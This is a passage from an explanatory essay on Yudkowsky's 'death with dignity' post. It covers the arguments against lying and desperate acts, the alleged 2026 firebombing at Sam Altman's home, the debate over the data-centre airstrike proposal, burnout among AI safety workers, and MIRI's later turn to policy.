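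The conclusion changes if the plan has little effect when the assumption behind it is false. A researcher who quietly spends a year on a long shot may lose only that year, so she can judge the plan against what else she could have done in that time. Someone whose plan would make powerful enemies or reveal how to build a dangerous system has to count those effects too.

People can also give an unlikely possibility a lot of weight in their plans without believing it. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident in a model that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, but allows a 10% chance that a milder model is right and the chance of survival is 50%. A project worth one bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival under the first model and 16.7 under the second. Weighted by the pessimist's confidence in each model, about 95% of the benefit comes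 from the milder one. The pessimist therefore has good reason to favour projects that would help if the milder model is right.

Poor odds can also justify bolder choices. One LessWrong writer, with Yudkowsky's post in mind, described an American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left. Short, safe passes might produce one or two of the four touchdowns it needs, so it should throw long passes, even if 95% of them fail. Thomas Kwa's model, in which alignment succeeds if research quality exceeds a threshold, gives a similar result. If bolder research doubles the spread of possible quality without changing the average, a pessimist's 1% chance of success rises to about 9%, while an optimist's 80% chance falls to about 67% because the optimist had more to lose from unpredictability.

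The model supports ambitious research more than desperate schemes, which are likely to make outcomes worse on average as well as more variable. It also leaves out the harm a failed attempt can do to other people. Unlike a failed pass, which ends only one team's attempt, a discredited AI safety campaign may make officials less willing to listen to the next one.

The case for hopeful planning is strongest when the planning itself makes the hoped-for outcome more likely. In a preface to the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky wrote that the researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that gloom about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it is impossible won't try. For example, two companies might each be willing to slow down if the other did, yet both keep racing because neither expects the other to agree. Yudkowsky added that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed likely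 to prefer coordination to destroying the world, and that people who shared that preference should consider joining whoever was ahead. He thought this would be worthwhile even if it delayed the end by only a year.

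## Why does the stance rule out lying, panic and desperate acts?

In Q3 to Q5 of the 2022 post, Yudkowsky argues that the usual rules still apply to somebody who expects the world to end. His imagined reader asks about wailing in the streets, lying to keep people calm and breaking moral rules for the sake of survival. Yudkowsky first calls such things undignified. When the reader keeps asking for a reason based on "cold-blooded calculation", he explains why he thinks they would also make survival less likely.

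### Panic and lies

Yudkowsky tells readers who need to break down to do it in private or with a trusted friend. Public panic would link a true belief to people who act foolishly and can't control their emotions. If a surprise later gave humanity a chance, the people who understood the danger would find it harder to get others to listen.

Yudkowsky does want people to say openly that they expect AI to cause human extinction. In 2023 he wrote in TIME magazine that everyone would die if AI development went ahead, which is alarming but isn't panic. Still, a calm prediction of extinction can sound hysterical to someone who finds it absurd.

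The reader then suggests lying. If people believed everything was fine, they wouldn't get in the way, and supporters who had heard there was plenty of hope would give more money. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can't coordinate even with each other. They would also have to undo the deception just when they needed the public to believe them and act.

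Bayes' rule shows how much credibility researchers would lose by lying. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has found a real solution, and a researcher tells her that somebody has. If researchers say this 90% of the time when it is true and 1% of the time when it is false, her estimate should rise to about 83%. If they instead say it 50% of the time when it is false, to keep spirits up, her estimate should rise only to about 9%, and she would probably do nothing even if the solution was real.

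This is an argument against lies that people are likely to discover. It is weaker against one small lie that nobody discovers, but falsely reassuring the whole public would require many people to lie for several years. Yudkowsky also doubts that people who deceived others this way would stay honest with themselves. He doesn't object to keeping research secret.

### Robbing a bank to help the poor

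Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Yudkowsky thinks only some people can follow it safely, and he explains why with the example of robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor.

Some people immediately think of the robbery's indirect effects. The robber may get caught, insurance will cost more, and people will trust each other less, especially if others copy the idea. They count all of these as consequences, so they conclude that consequentialism forbids the robbery.

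Others count only the obvious benefit to the poor. They may well object that society would fall apart if everyone robbed banks, but they treat this as an argument against consequentialism, not as one of the consequences. They think the theory requires them to do anything that is shown to have a good consequence. Yudkowsky advises these people to stop calculating and ask informally whether an act is good or bad. Otherwise, he says, they will end up like film villains whose grand schemes the audience knows will fail.

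The imagined reader protests that effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, already know not to rob banks. Yudkowsky replies that the reader has just proposed something similar. Lying to supporters for money also brings an obvious gain now and a less obvious loss of trust later. A person who has only memorised that robbery is wrong won't recognise the same mistake in another form.

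People who overlook indirect consequences may not know that they do. The imagined reader assumed the warning was meant for somebody else, and a real reader could easily do the same. It would be safer to ask everyone to keep to the ordinary rules, including people who think they are good at reasoning about indirect consequences.

One commenter suspected that people often cite unintended consequences as an excuse. People who are uncomfortable about breaking a popular rule can look for bad side effects until they find enough to justify keeping it, and then stop looking. They claim to care only about results but act as though the rule itself mattered to them. That is a fair criticism of how people argue, but the commenter agreed that such rules are useful and have held up over time. When nobody can trace all the effects of a new kind of act, that record is some of the best evidence available.

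### Would the restraint survive a plan that might work?

Yudkowsky writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." Someone who betrays their principles and then dies with everyone else has gained nothing. He allows that the point might be arguable if the world were really going to be saved. He calls himself "relatively safe" to be around because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he is sure that no such act would. He won't promise to "play nice", but he mostly expects to, because he doesn't think he will have better options.

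On its own, this argument gives people less reason for restraint the less pessimistic they are. Suppose somebody thinks humanity has a 50% chance of survival and that sabotaging a company would raise it to 60%. The claim that sabotage would achieve nothing won't persuade her, so she needs some other reason not to do it.

The argument also conflicts with the way Yudkowsky measures dignity. An act that raises the chance of survival from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 earns one bit of dignity, and he asks readers to value such gains even though everyone will probably die. He can't then dismiss a ruthless act just because survival is unlikely. He has to show either that the act would lower the odds of survival or that it would be wrong even if it raised them.

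One commenter said he valued nothing above the preservation of humanity, and that people should break moral rules if doing so raised the chance of success by 1 in 100,000. A gain of that size would save about 80,000 lives on average. His ideas for buying time included halting the supply of computer chips and shunning people who make AI more capable. He also imagined pairs of researchers with free access to methamphetamine and LSD, in which one researcher controlled an electrode in the other's pleasure centres.

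Yudkowsky asked a commenter whether the plan was really to do the bad thing when everybody would almost certainly die anyway. He told the commenter to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a positive surprise. He thought people who abandon their ethics tend to assume they must be getting something in return.

A stronger answer, from another reader, was that most people misjudge effects this small and often get even the sign wrong. If the commenter were right about the direction only 40% of the time, and his acts did as much harm when he was wrong as good when he was right, each would cause 16,000 deaths on average. The harm could easily be larger than the good. A 1% chance that an act would discredit other safety work, and so reduce humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, would cancel the whole expected gain. The commenter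 would have to know that this risk was below 1% to know that the act was worthwhile, and he admitted that he wasn't well calibrated on probabilities that small.

Unlike the argument about price, this one applies at any P(doom). A would-be saboteur who puts the chance of survival at 50% also has to ask how she knows that sabotage would help, and she has much more to lose if she is wrong. The argument is weakest against an act with a large and well-supported benefit. Another reader thought that measures that made human life dramatically worse might be worth considering if they secured the whole future, but obviously not if they gained only three more years. People who want to rule out such measures even when they would secure the whole future have to say that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and the post doesn't quite say that.

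### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The reader also asks whether it is wise to speak plainly about doom when doing so may drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky accepts the risk. He says he tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and it worked no better than the other things he had tried. He sees no remaining plans that a panic could disrupt. He also thinks that in any future where people survive, they do so partly because they talked about the danger. He says he failed to teach what he knew to self-proclaimed fans who seem less safe than he is.

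Four years later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had written about AI and human extinction, allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI affidavit supporting the federal charges, he travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's two neighbouring houses at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found more incendiary devices, kerosene and a document.

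Villalobos describes the document as having three parts. The first listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI company executives, board members and investors. In it, Moreno-Gama wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example" to show he was sincere. The second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

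Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama, who was 20, with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. He also faces state charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

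The two sides disagree about why he did it. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis (both remarks are in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. A judge then scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

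### Do forecasts of doom encourage violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence. Altman called on people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* responded that he and other heads of AI companies had spent a decade talking about AI in the same terms. In 2015 Altman had said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So a person could come to fear extinction without reading Yudkowsky, and Villalobos doesn't say where Moreno-Gama got his ideas.

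The document connects the alleged attack to a belief in extinction. If the defence is right about psychosis, illness may explain why the defendant acted on a belief that many people hold without turning violent, and the belief may explain why he chose Altman. One case can't show how often forecasts of extinction lead to violence, or whether he would have attacked somebody else without them.

Forecasts of near-certain doom still give particular reason to worry. Somebody who puts P(doom) at 10% expects to have a future and would lose most of it by going to prison, while somebody who puts it at 99% may feel they have little left to lose. Yudkowsky aims his advice at exactly such people, telling them that a desperate act would gain them nothing. But a person can hear the forecast without the advice, and somebody in a psychotic state may not be able to follow the argument.

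Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI also condemned the violence and said that the suspect had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). They still had to answer questions about him, and his behaviour affected how the public saw everyone who shared his belief. This is close to the damage Yudkowsky had predicted from panic.

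Moreno-Gama had joined Pause AI's online forum about two years earlier and posted around 34 messages. The group said none explicitly called for violence, though one was "ambiguous". The group also argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. That is plausible, although access to such a forum evidently wasn't enough in this case.

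Some people in the movement have tried to prevent violence more directly. *You can't trust violence* describes how its writer called AI companies to warn their security teams about a former leader of Stop AI, who had disappeared after hinting that he might attack OpenAI. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the great majority of prominent people who fear extinction from AI had condemned violence for years. He also expected it to become harder to explain how bad the situation is without encouraging threats or attacks.

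### Yudkowsky's answer, and what readers made of it

Yudkowsky responded to the attack with an essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. It opens with the libertarian observation that all government rests on violence, since somebody who refuses to pay taxes and resists every penalty will eventually face a gun. He accepts this but distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. Lawful force is predictable, because people can know in advance what will provoke it and avoid doing it, while a vigilante's targets have no such assurance.

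He also argued that terrorism usually fails. He wrote that nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often, especially in countries with working police, because factions that abandon their morals lose public sympathy. "There is no sin so great that it just has to be helpful", he wrote, comparing the attacker's mistake to thinking that killing puppies could cure a child's cancer.

Readers disputed both the evidence and the kind of argument he was making. One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarised his literature review on protests, which included a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues. It covered experiments in which people read news stories about peaceful or violent protests and then rated the cause. Reading about peaceful protest raised support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 (95% confidence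 interval −0.19 to 0.12).

These results favor peaceful protest, but they don't establish that violence reduces support, since the interval includes zero. They also measure opinions, which may not match what a movement achieves. Another reader suspected publication bias, because few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. Some commenters brought up the American and Russian revolutions, but others thought these had little in common with one man throwing a firebomb in a country with functioning police.

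The bigger complaint was that "it wouldn't work" is a weak way to condemn attempted murder. Some asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it were practical. According to one commenter, he replied that he hadn't said that, and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". Others worried about AI said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that saying so wouldn't persuade someone already considering it.

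The two kinds of argument suit different listeners. A person who believes that murder could save billions of lives may dismiss a moral rule but still listen to the argument that OpenAI would replace its chief executive, or that its rivals would carry on. The public needs to know that the people making this argument would refuse to kill even if it seemed likely to work. The 2022 post is aimed mainly at the person considering murder, and its remarks about price give the public some reason for doubt. The older essay goes further in rejecting such acts, and the post would have reassured more people if it had included that essay's conclusion.

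Some readers also asked what happens if governments refuse to act because companies have too much influence over politicians. One pointed out that states can break their own rules, and that Parliament had the better claim to be upholding the law when it fought Charles I. That is a reasonable objection to treating governments as the only lawful authority, but it doesn't justify a lone attacker, who acts without public rules or anyone to hold him to them.

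### Did the call for airstrikes license private violence?

The distinction between state force and private violence had already caused controversy in 2023, when Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics feared that this would encourage people to consider any action that a quick calculation seemed to justify. One wrote that it was time to take the warnings against naive utilitarianism seriously, now that a prominent member of the community was calling for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers.

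A defender replied that wanting treaties "with teeth" did not make it "open season" on ideas that merely sounded as extreme, and referred readers to the questions and answers in the "death with dignity" post. The post is good evidence of Yudkowsky's own view because he rejected desperate schemes there a year before the article appeared, so he can't have invented the distinction to excuse the article.

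Critics answered that the phrase "treaties with teeth" made the proposal sound milder than it was, because Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries that had never signed. A defender compared this to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose supporters might also expect a response to a country that did not join and openly built such weapons. He added that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Another reader thought that people with unusually high estimates of doom should be wary of taking extreme action themselves, but saw less danger in their advising governments, which also hear from more moderate experts.

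This is why a call for state force doesn't justify private violence. A government has to persuade other officials, consider opposing advice and announce its policy, and each step gives somebody a chance to catch a mistake. A lone attacker relies entirely on his own judgement, which can go badly wrong, as the bank-robbery example shows. *You can't trust violence* makes the same distinction, and calls preventing everyone's death about as legitimate a use of state force as there could be.

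People outside these discussions may still hear only that a leading pessimist wants to bomb data centres. Yudkowsky has at times made this more likely. In an earlier interview, he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved the use of nuclear weapons. He later said that he had forgotten the remark, had been speaking off the cuff and did not endorse it as a policy, and he apologised for the example. One reader quoted the interview under the 2026 essay without mentioning this retraction, which drew a complaint that the omission was disingenuous. In the essay, Yudkowsky said the claim that he had proposed "nuking datacenters" was a fabrication.

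## Does the framing keep people working or discourage them?

Yudkowsky offered dignity as a goal that would keep people working when survival looked hopeless. Commenters on the 2022 post disagreed about whether it would.

A commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity was, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, and didn't want to survive and then remember having settled for dignity. AI_WAIFU also predicted that the attitude would push people into "ineffective doomerism", but didn't dispute the odds of survival. Bensinger took the comment as a disagreement about psychology, and said he loved both it and the post.

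Other readers said the post had spurred them to act. One had read it alongside a report on an alignment proposal that seemed unworkable, concluded that nobody knew what to do, and resolved to try to solve alignment. This reader planned to spend four days on the problem that month and expected it to remain a hobby because they saw no suitable organisations in Europe. Another reader thought that looking for ways to prevent catastrophe might be worth more than a highly paid job, but that art seemed a better use of the time if the chance of success was literally 0%. Yudkowsky's loose use of "0%" could therefore have led this reader to choose art over trying to prevent catastrophe.

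The post also made some readers miserable. One said it had brought them to tears. Another went drinking after replying to a reminder that facing reality doesn't require feeling awful by saying that for some people it does. But one reader found it healthy to no longer have to believe that things would work out, comparing it to "noticing your feet on the ground". Someone replied that this rang true now but had been false at other times in their life, so a person's reaction may change over time.

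These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment. They show that both reactions happen, but not which is more common, because people who lost interest in AI safety had little reason to say so, and those who announced a new start may have soon stopped. The upvotes don't show which is more common either. When a reader asked why people had upvoted a post that seemed unlikely to make anyone happier or more productive, some said they valued frank talk, and one had wanted to give Yudkowsky a hug.

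The post's effect is also hard to separate from that of other news. In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), the LessWrong writer Ruby reported that people were deciding to enter the field, and that AI laboratories had published impressive new results in the same two weeks. Some of the newcomers might have come without the post.

### What discourages people

A discouraged reader may be reacting to the forecast, to Yudkowsky's criticism of other people's plans, or to the slogan. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had "taken a hit". The researcher blamed Yudkowsky's constant talk of how "all your plans will fail", so a better slogan might not have helped. Ladish was sure this was a real problem but didn't know how large it was.

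He still wanted Yudkowsky to keep looking for flaws in people's plans. A researcher can try to fix a particular flaw, but hearing that every plan will fail gives them nothing to fix. More specific criticism could therefore be just as harsh and do less damage.

Ladish was very confident that the slogan was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that "playing to your outs" worked better for him and people like him. He was not very confident that that phrase would be a good replacement for everyone.

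### Would another slogan work better?

One commenter proposed replacing every "dignity" in the post with "heroism", and expected the change to do more good without making the forecast less accurate. The commenter argued that among people with accurate beliefs, those with positive attitudes outperform those with negative ones. This is plausible, but the commenter called it an empirical fact without citing evidence.

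AI_WAIFU had also appealed to heroes, including the version of Harry Potter in Yudkowsky's fan fiction. A critic replied that Harry doesn't exist, so his attitude is irrelevant to the one real people should have. The commenter who preferred heroism thought the popularity of such characters was evidence of which attitudes people like to adopt. That is a fair argument about what inspires people, but it isn't evidence that heroic gambles work, because authors can make their heroes succeed.

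A call for heroism also does less to discourage some of the things Yudkowsky wanted to forbid. Fictional heroes often lie to the public or break into a laboratory to save the world, but it is harder to picture somebody doing these things with dignity. Joe Collman, who had warned about unknown outs, guessed that Yudkowsky chose dignity partly because it suggests caution. A slogan for people who may feel desperate has to restrain them as well as encourage them, and the most rousing slogan may do the least to restrain them.

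Readers suggested several compromises, including "die with honor", "failing with style" and "die fighting with dignity". The reader who suggested the last one thought Yudkowsky had meant dying as a soldier would, but that the usual association of "death with dignity" with assisted dying was too strong to overcome. This reader also suspected that others liked "playing to your outs" because it was less depressing, and doubted that it directed them toward useful work.

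Bensinger advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality, while AI_WAIFU was guarding against losing motivation. He defended the post but said he wouldn't recommend its framing to everyone doing good work on the long-term future, because he expected their minds to work very differently.

An attitude that helps more people than it harms can still be a bad one to urge on everybody. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers adopt the slogan, and ten of them work 20% harder while five give up. The field gains the equivalent of two people's work and loses the work of five. If the five had used a different framing and kept working as before, the field would have had the same gain and lost nobody.

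A weakness of his advice is that people can tell which framing energizes them more easily than which one distorts their judgement. A researcher who convinces herself that her method will succeed may work harder for months and conclude that optimism works for her. She would need to check her predictions as well as her mood, perhaps by writing down what she expects her experiments to show and comparing this with the results.

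### What research on frightening messages suggests

Psychologists have long studied fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to get people to act against it. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* outlines a model of these appeals by the communication scholar Kim Witte. In this model, people judge how severe a threat is, how likely it is to affect them, and whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger. If they see a serious threat but no useful response, they may try to control their fear instead, for instance by avoiding the subject.

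*Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of vaccination messages, summarises an early meta-analysis by Witte and Allen, which found that fear appeals can make a health threat seem more severe and change behaviour, at least as long as people believe they can protect themselves. A later, more comprehensive meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals were particularly effective under specific circumstances.

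On this model, the 2022 post looks risky. It describes the worst possible threat and tells readers they will probably fail to avert it, so one would expect some of them to stop thinking about it. The reader who went drinking fits that prediction.

But Yudkowsky does give readers something they can do. To feel able to act, people need to believe both that they can take the recommended step and that it will help. He assures readers that they can take the step, but he asks them to accept a small improvement in the odds as a real achievement. Vaccination research is little help in predicting whether people will accept this, because a vaccine offers much better protection than a rise in the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%.

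Fear appeals also seem to work better when they recommend a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommend doing something for a long time. That makes the post better suited to prompting a donation or a job application than to sustaining years of research, even though it was meant mainly to help people already doing that research.

Health campaigns also often tell people about a danger they had ignored, whereas alignment researchers have usually thought about extinction for years. The research on fear is therefore more relevant to how newcomers react to the forecast than to whether these researchers benefit from thinking about dignity.

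Even for health messages, the evidence on fear appeals is disputed. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that they provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, while proponents say they improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Fear appeals can also backfire. When Nyhan and colleagues showed people images of sick children to encourage vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism increased.

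Studies also tend to measure what people say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only reviewed study that measured behaviour, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many got vaccinated. The readers who vowed to work on alignment in April 2022 were also reporting intentions.

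### How one could test the slogans

Climate researchers have developed a design that would be more informative. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran what they call an intervention tournament, a single study that compares many ways of changing people's minds or behaviour. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports that 258 researchers took part. They tested 11 interventions proposed by experts and gathered responses from 59,508 eligible people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023.

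Separate studies are hard to compare because they may differ in their participants, tasks and measures. A tournament avoids this problem and can also show that a popular method doesn't work. In another climate tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, feedback on people's carbon footprints didn't change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations promote such feedback.

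Researchers could run a similar test on Yudkowsky's slogan. They could give everybody the same gloomy forecast, then randomly assign each person an appeal to dignity, an appeal to heroism, Ladish's advice about outs, or nothing more. A year later, they could check who was still working on the problem and how accurate their beliefs were. Asking people how inspired they felt right after reading would be easier but much less useful.

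The main obstacle to measuring the effect is the small size of the field. Suppose 80% of specialists who heard no slogan would still be working on AI safety a year later, and a good slogan would raise this to 85%. A study would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A 2025 estimate, probably an undercount, put the full-time workforce of AI safety organisations at about 1,100. Even a study that recruited all of them could miss a worthwhile effect, so researchers would probably have to include students and others thinking of joining the field, who may react differently.

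### How people in the field are coping

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement organisation ClearerThinking.org, surveyed people working on existential risks, animal welfare and other problems they consider especially important. He described the results in a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

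Very few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but most found the work psychologically difficult. The median respondent reported six different problems. Some 52% said the difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
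| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Yudkowsky's advice is mainly a remedy for hopelessness, but more than twice as many people had trouble switching off as felt hopeless. For them, the useful part may be his permission to rest after a long effort. The other parts could make things worse, because someone who already feels guilty may hear that fighting slightly longer earns slightly more dignity and decide not to go home. Measuring dignity also gives people in these communities something to compete over. Greenberg warned that they may already compete over who can push themselves hardest, because they expect others to admire them for it.

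The survey was small, and people who found their work distressing may have been more willing to answer. It may also have missed the worst cases, since people who had already quit were less likely to take part. The published figures don't separate AI safety from the other causes or show respondents' attitudes toward doom.

The figures also don't show that the prospect of extinction causes the distress. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had used an AI model to find comparable figures, pointed to an international survey by the journal Nature in which 51% of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety might prefer to blame their distress on the importance of their mission, because long hours, poor boundaries and competition for status are less flattering explanations.

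Someone objected that academia has too many PhDs and too little money, while AI safety has plenty of funding. The commenter replied that many people in AI safety also move between short fellowships and temporary grants, and that one well-known training programme had recently accepted only 4–7% of applicants. So both fields could cause similar distress for similar reasons, though thinking about extinction could still add to it in AI safety.

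A small survey in Australia and New Zealand also suggests that ordinary career problems matter a lot. The organiser interviewed 35 people who worked in AI safety or wanted to, drew up a list of 15 obstacles, and asked 37 people to rate them from 0 to 5. The highest ratings went to a lack of local, well-paid jobs (3.11) and a lack of mentors (3.03). About 83% had feelings such as self-doubt or fear of failure at least sometimes. Expecting humanity to die was not among the 15 obstacles, but the interviews were about careers, so people may have had little reason to bring it up.

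### The advice that followed

Ruby's guide, published less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, gave six pieces of advice:

1. Work out what you expect to happen, instead of simply absorbing other people's alarm.
2. Find a way of coping that suits you and keeps you in touch with reality.
3. Be gentle with yourself, since it may take weeks or months to come to terms with the situation.
4. Don't act rashly, or be quick to urge others to.
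5. Be patient if you can't contribute yet.
6. Beware of the unilateralist's curse.

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of many people can take an action that affects them all. Suppose 20 people independently consider a harmful political campaign, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it's a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Ruby therefore urged people to talk to others who work on AI risk before starting anything they couldn't undo.

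Some readers found the advice to form their own view the hardest to follow. One had read LessWrong for years but couldn't judge which experts to believe, and had the impression that he should quit his job and borrow money for a machine-learning degree. Others told him that he could apply for grants and that the field also needed people without such a degree. Another reader was wary of his own alarm because he thought the right blogs could have made him just as alarmed about climate change or hyperinflation. Both had good reason to wait before changing their lives, and the guide allowed for that.

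Other writers collected advice of this kind. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2023) sorts posts by whether they focus on wellbeing or determination, and marks Ruby's guide "Start here". It suggests that some readers may need to grieve and others to turn their terror into motivation. Two years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby stood by the earlier advice but called it "not really a full answer" to expecting to lose everything and everyone one values. Another post published the same day gathered different people's approaches to the problem.

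Nate Soares suggested instead that people's moods needn't track how badly the world is doing. He called this "Detach the Grim-o-Meter". Ladish said he had detached his because it wasn't helping him. Bensinger contrasted this with advice to feel the emotions that match reality, and thought each approach helps some people but can go too far.

Therapy can help too, but a therapist who disputes the forecast may make things worse. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety* describes Bella, who doesn't know whether humanity has one year left or five. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, and she becomes more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her. Greenberg made a similar point about cognitive behavioural therapy. Therapists sometimes ask clients to weigh the evidence for a worry, but people who work on existential risk have usually done so already and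 concluded that the danger is real.

He recommended treating the constant state of alarm as a separate problem. Alarm prepares the body for drastic action, and staying in that state is unhealthy. Olympic athletes rest because they want to win, and he thought people working on existential risk should rest too, even if they cared only about results.

Some help is available, but people don't always use it. Rethink Wellbeing runs free group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and its operations lead said earlier groups suggested a possible gain of four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large benefit, but it is the provider's own estimate, and she mentioned no comparison group. One coach said that in nearly five years of work, perhaps a dozen people from the effective altruism community had approached them outside conferences, although a directory for that community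 listed 80 providers.

A climate activist who commented on Yudkowsky's post described more deliberate efforts to prevent burnout. The activist's group came to treat despair as a major threat to its work because some members had become too depressed to act. Members now ask which useful activities give them energy, and what would have to change for them to continue another decade. The activist said this was working, and that optimism was "neither necessary nor even beneficial" for the kind of hope that leads to action. This is one person's report, but it supports Yudkowsky's view that people can keep going without expecting to win.

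Working at a sustainable pace can produce more research even if AGI is much less than a decade away. A researcher who works 50% harder than she can sustain and burns out completely after two years will have done three normal years of work. She will have done more than a colleague who kept a steady pace only if AGI arrives within three years. If it takes five, the colleague will have done two more years of work and will still be working in the final months.

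## What did MIRI do after announcing it?

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, and denied that getting people to listen was the main problem. Less than two years later, MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities. By the end of 2025, it had a bestselling book and a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

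### The argument about politics in 2022

Some readers of the post thought Yudkowsky had given up on politics too early. One gave regulation a better than 50% chance of working if people seriously tried it. This reader argued that only large companies could afford the research, and that governments could easily inspect them because there were so few. Many AI researchers were wealthy and respected, so they had a lot to lose by breaking a law. The reader thought LessWrong could start the process, because influential bloggers read it and more famous writers read those bloggers. But the famous writers would need an argument they could check for themselves, and so far they had mostly heard an intuition.

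Others doubted that a ban could work. A law would have to define AGI research, and companies would look for ways around the definition. Governments might want to get AGI first for strategic reasons, and they could hardly check one another's software without very intrusive inspections.

The sceptics' test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The US government suspended federal funding for it but dropped the policy after three years. According to one commenter, the virologist Ralph Baric kept his funding in the meantime because officials decided that his work didn't count. Someone replied that supporters of regulation should win a ban on this research before attempting the much harder case of AGI, because they would either gain valuable experience or have their "dangerous optimism broken" sooner.

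This test doesn't show what a serious campaign could do, because gain-of-function research survived when few people worried about AI had campaigned against it. Another commenter pointed out that an old bureaucracy already controlled biology policy and disliked listening to outsiders. No such body controlled AI policy, and officials kept asking experts what they should do.

Vaniver asked what the law would say. An office that approved programs before anybody ran them would need staff who could recognise AGI code, and the technology industry would fight it. A law against AI that kills people wouldn't stop a company that believed its system was safe. Vaniver was more hopeful about limiting computing power, if AGI needs a lot of it. Another reader guessed that if AGI cost more than $1 billion to build, fewer than 20 Western firms could try, and each would have a reason to report rivals that cheated.

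*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a reply to MIRI's pessimism, asked how unlikely alignment had to become before people should look at alternatives. MIRI could have continued its own research, which it knew best, and told everyone else to try something different. A commenter answered that MIRI had been looking for alternatives and found them equally doomed.

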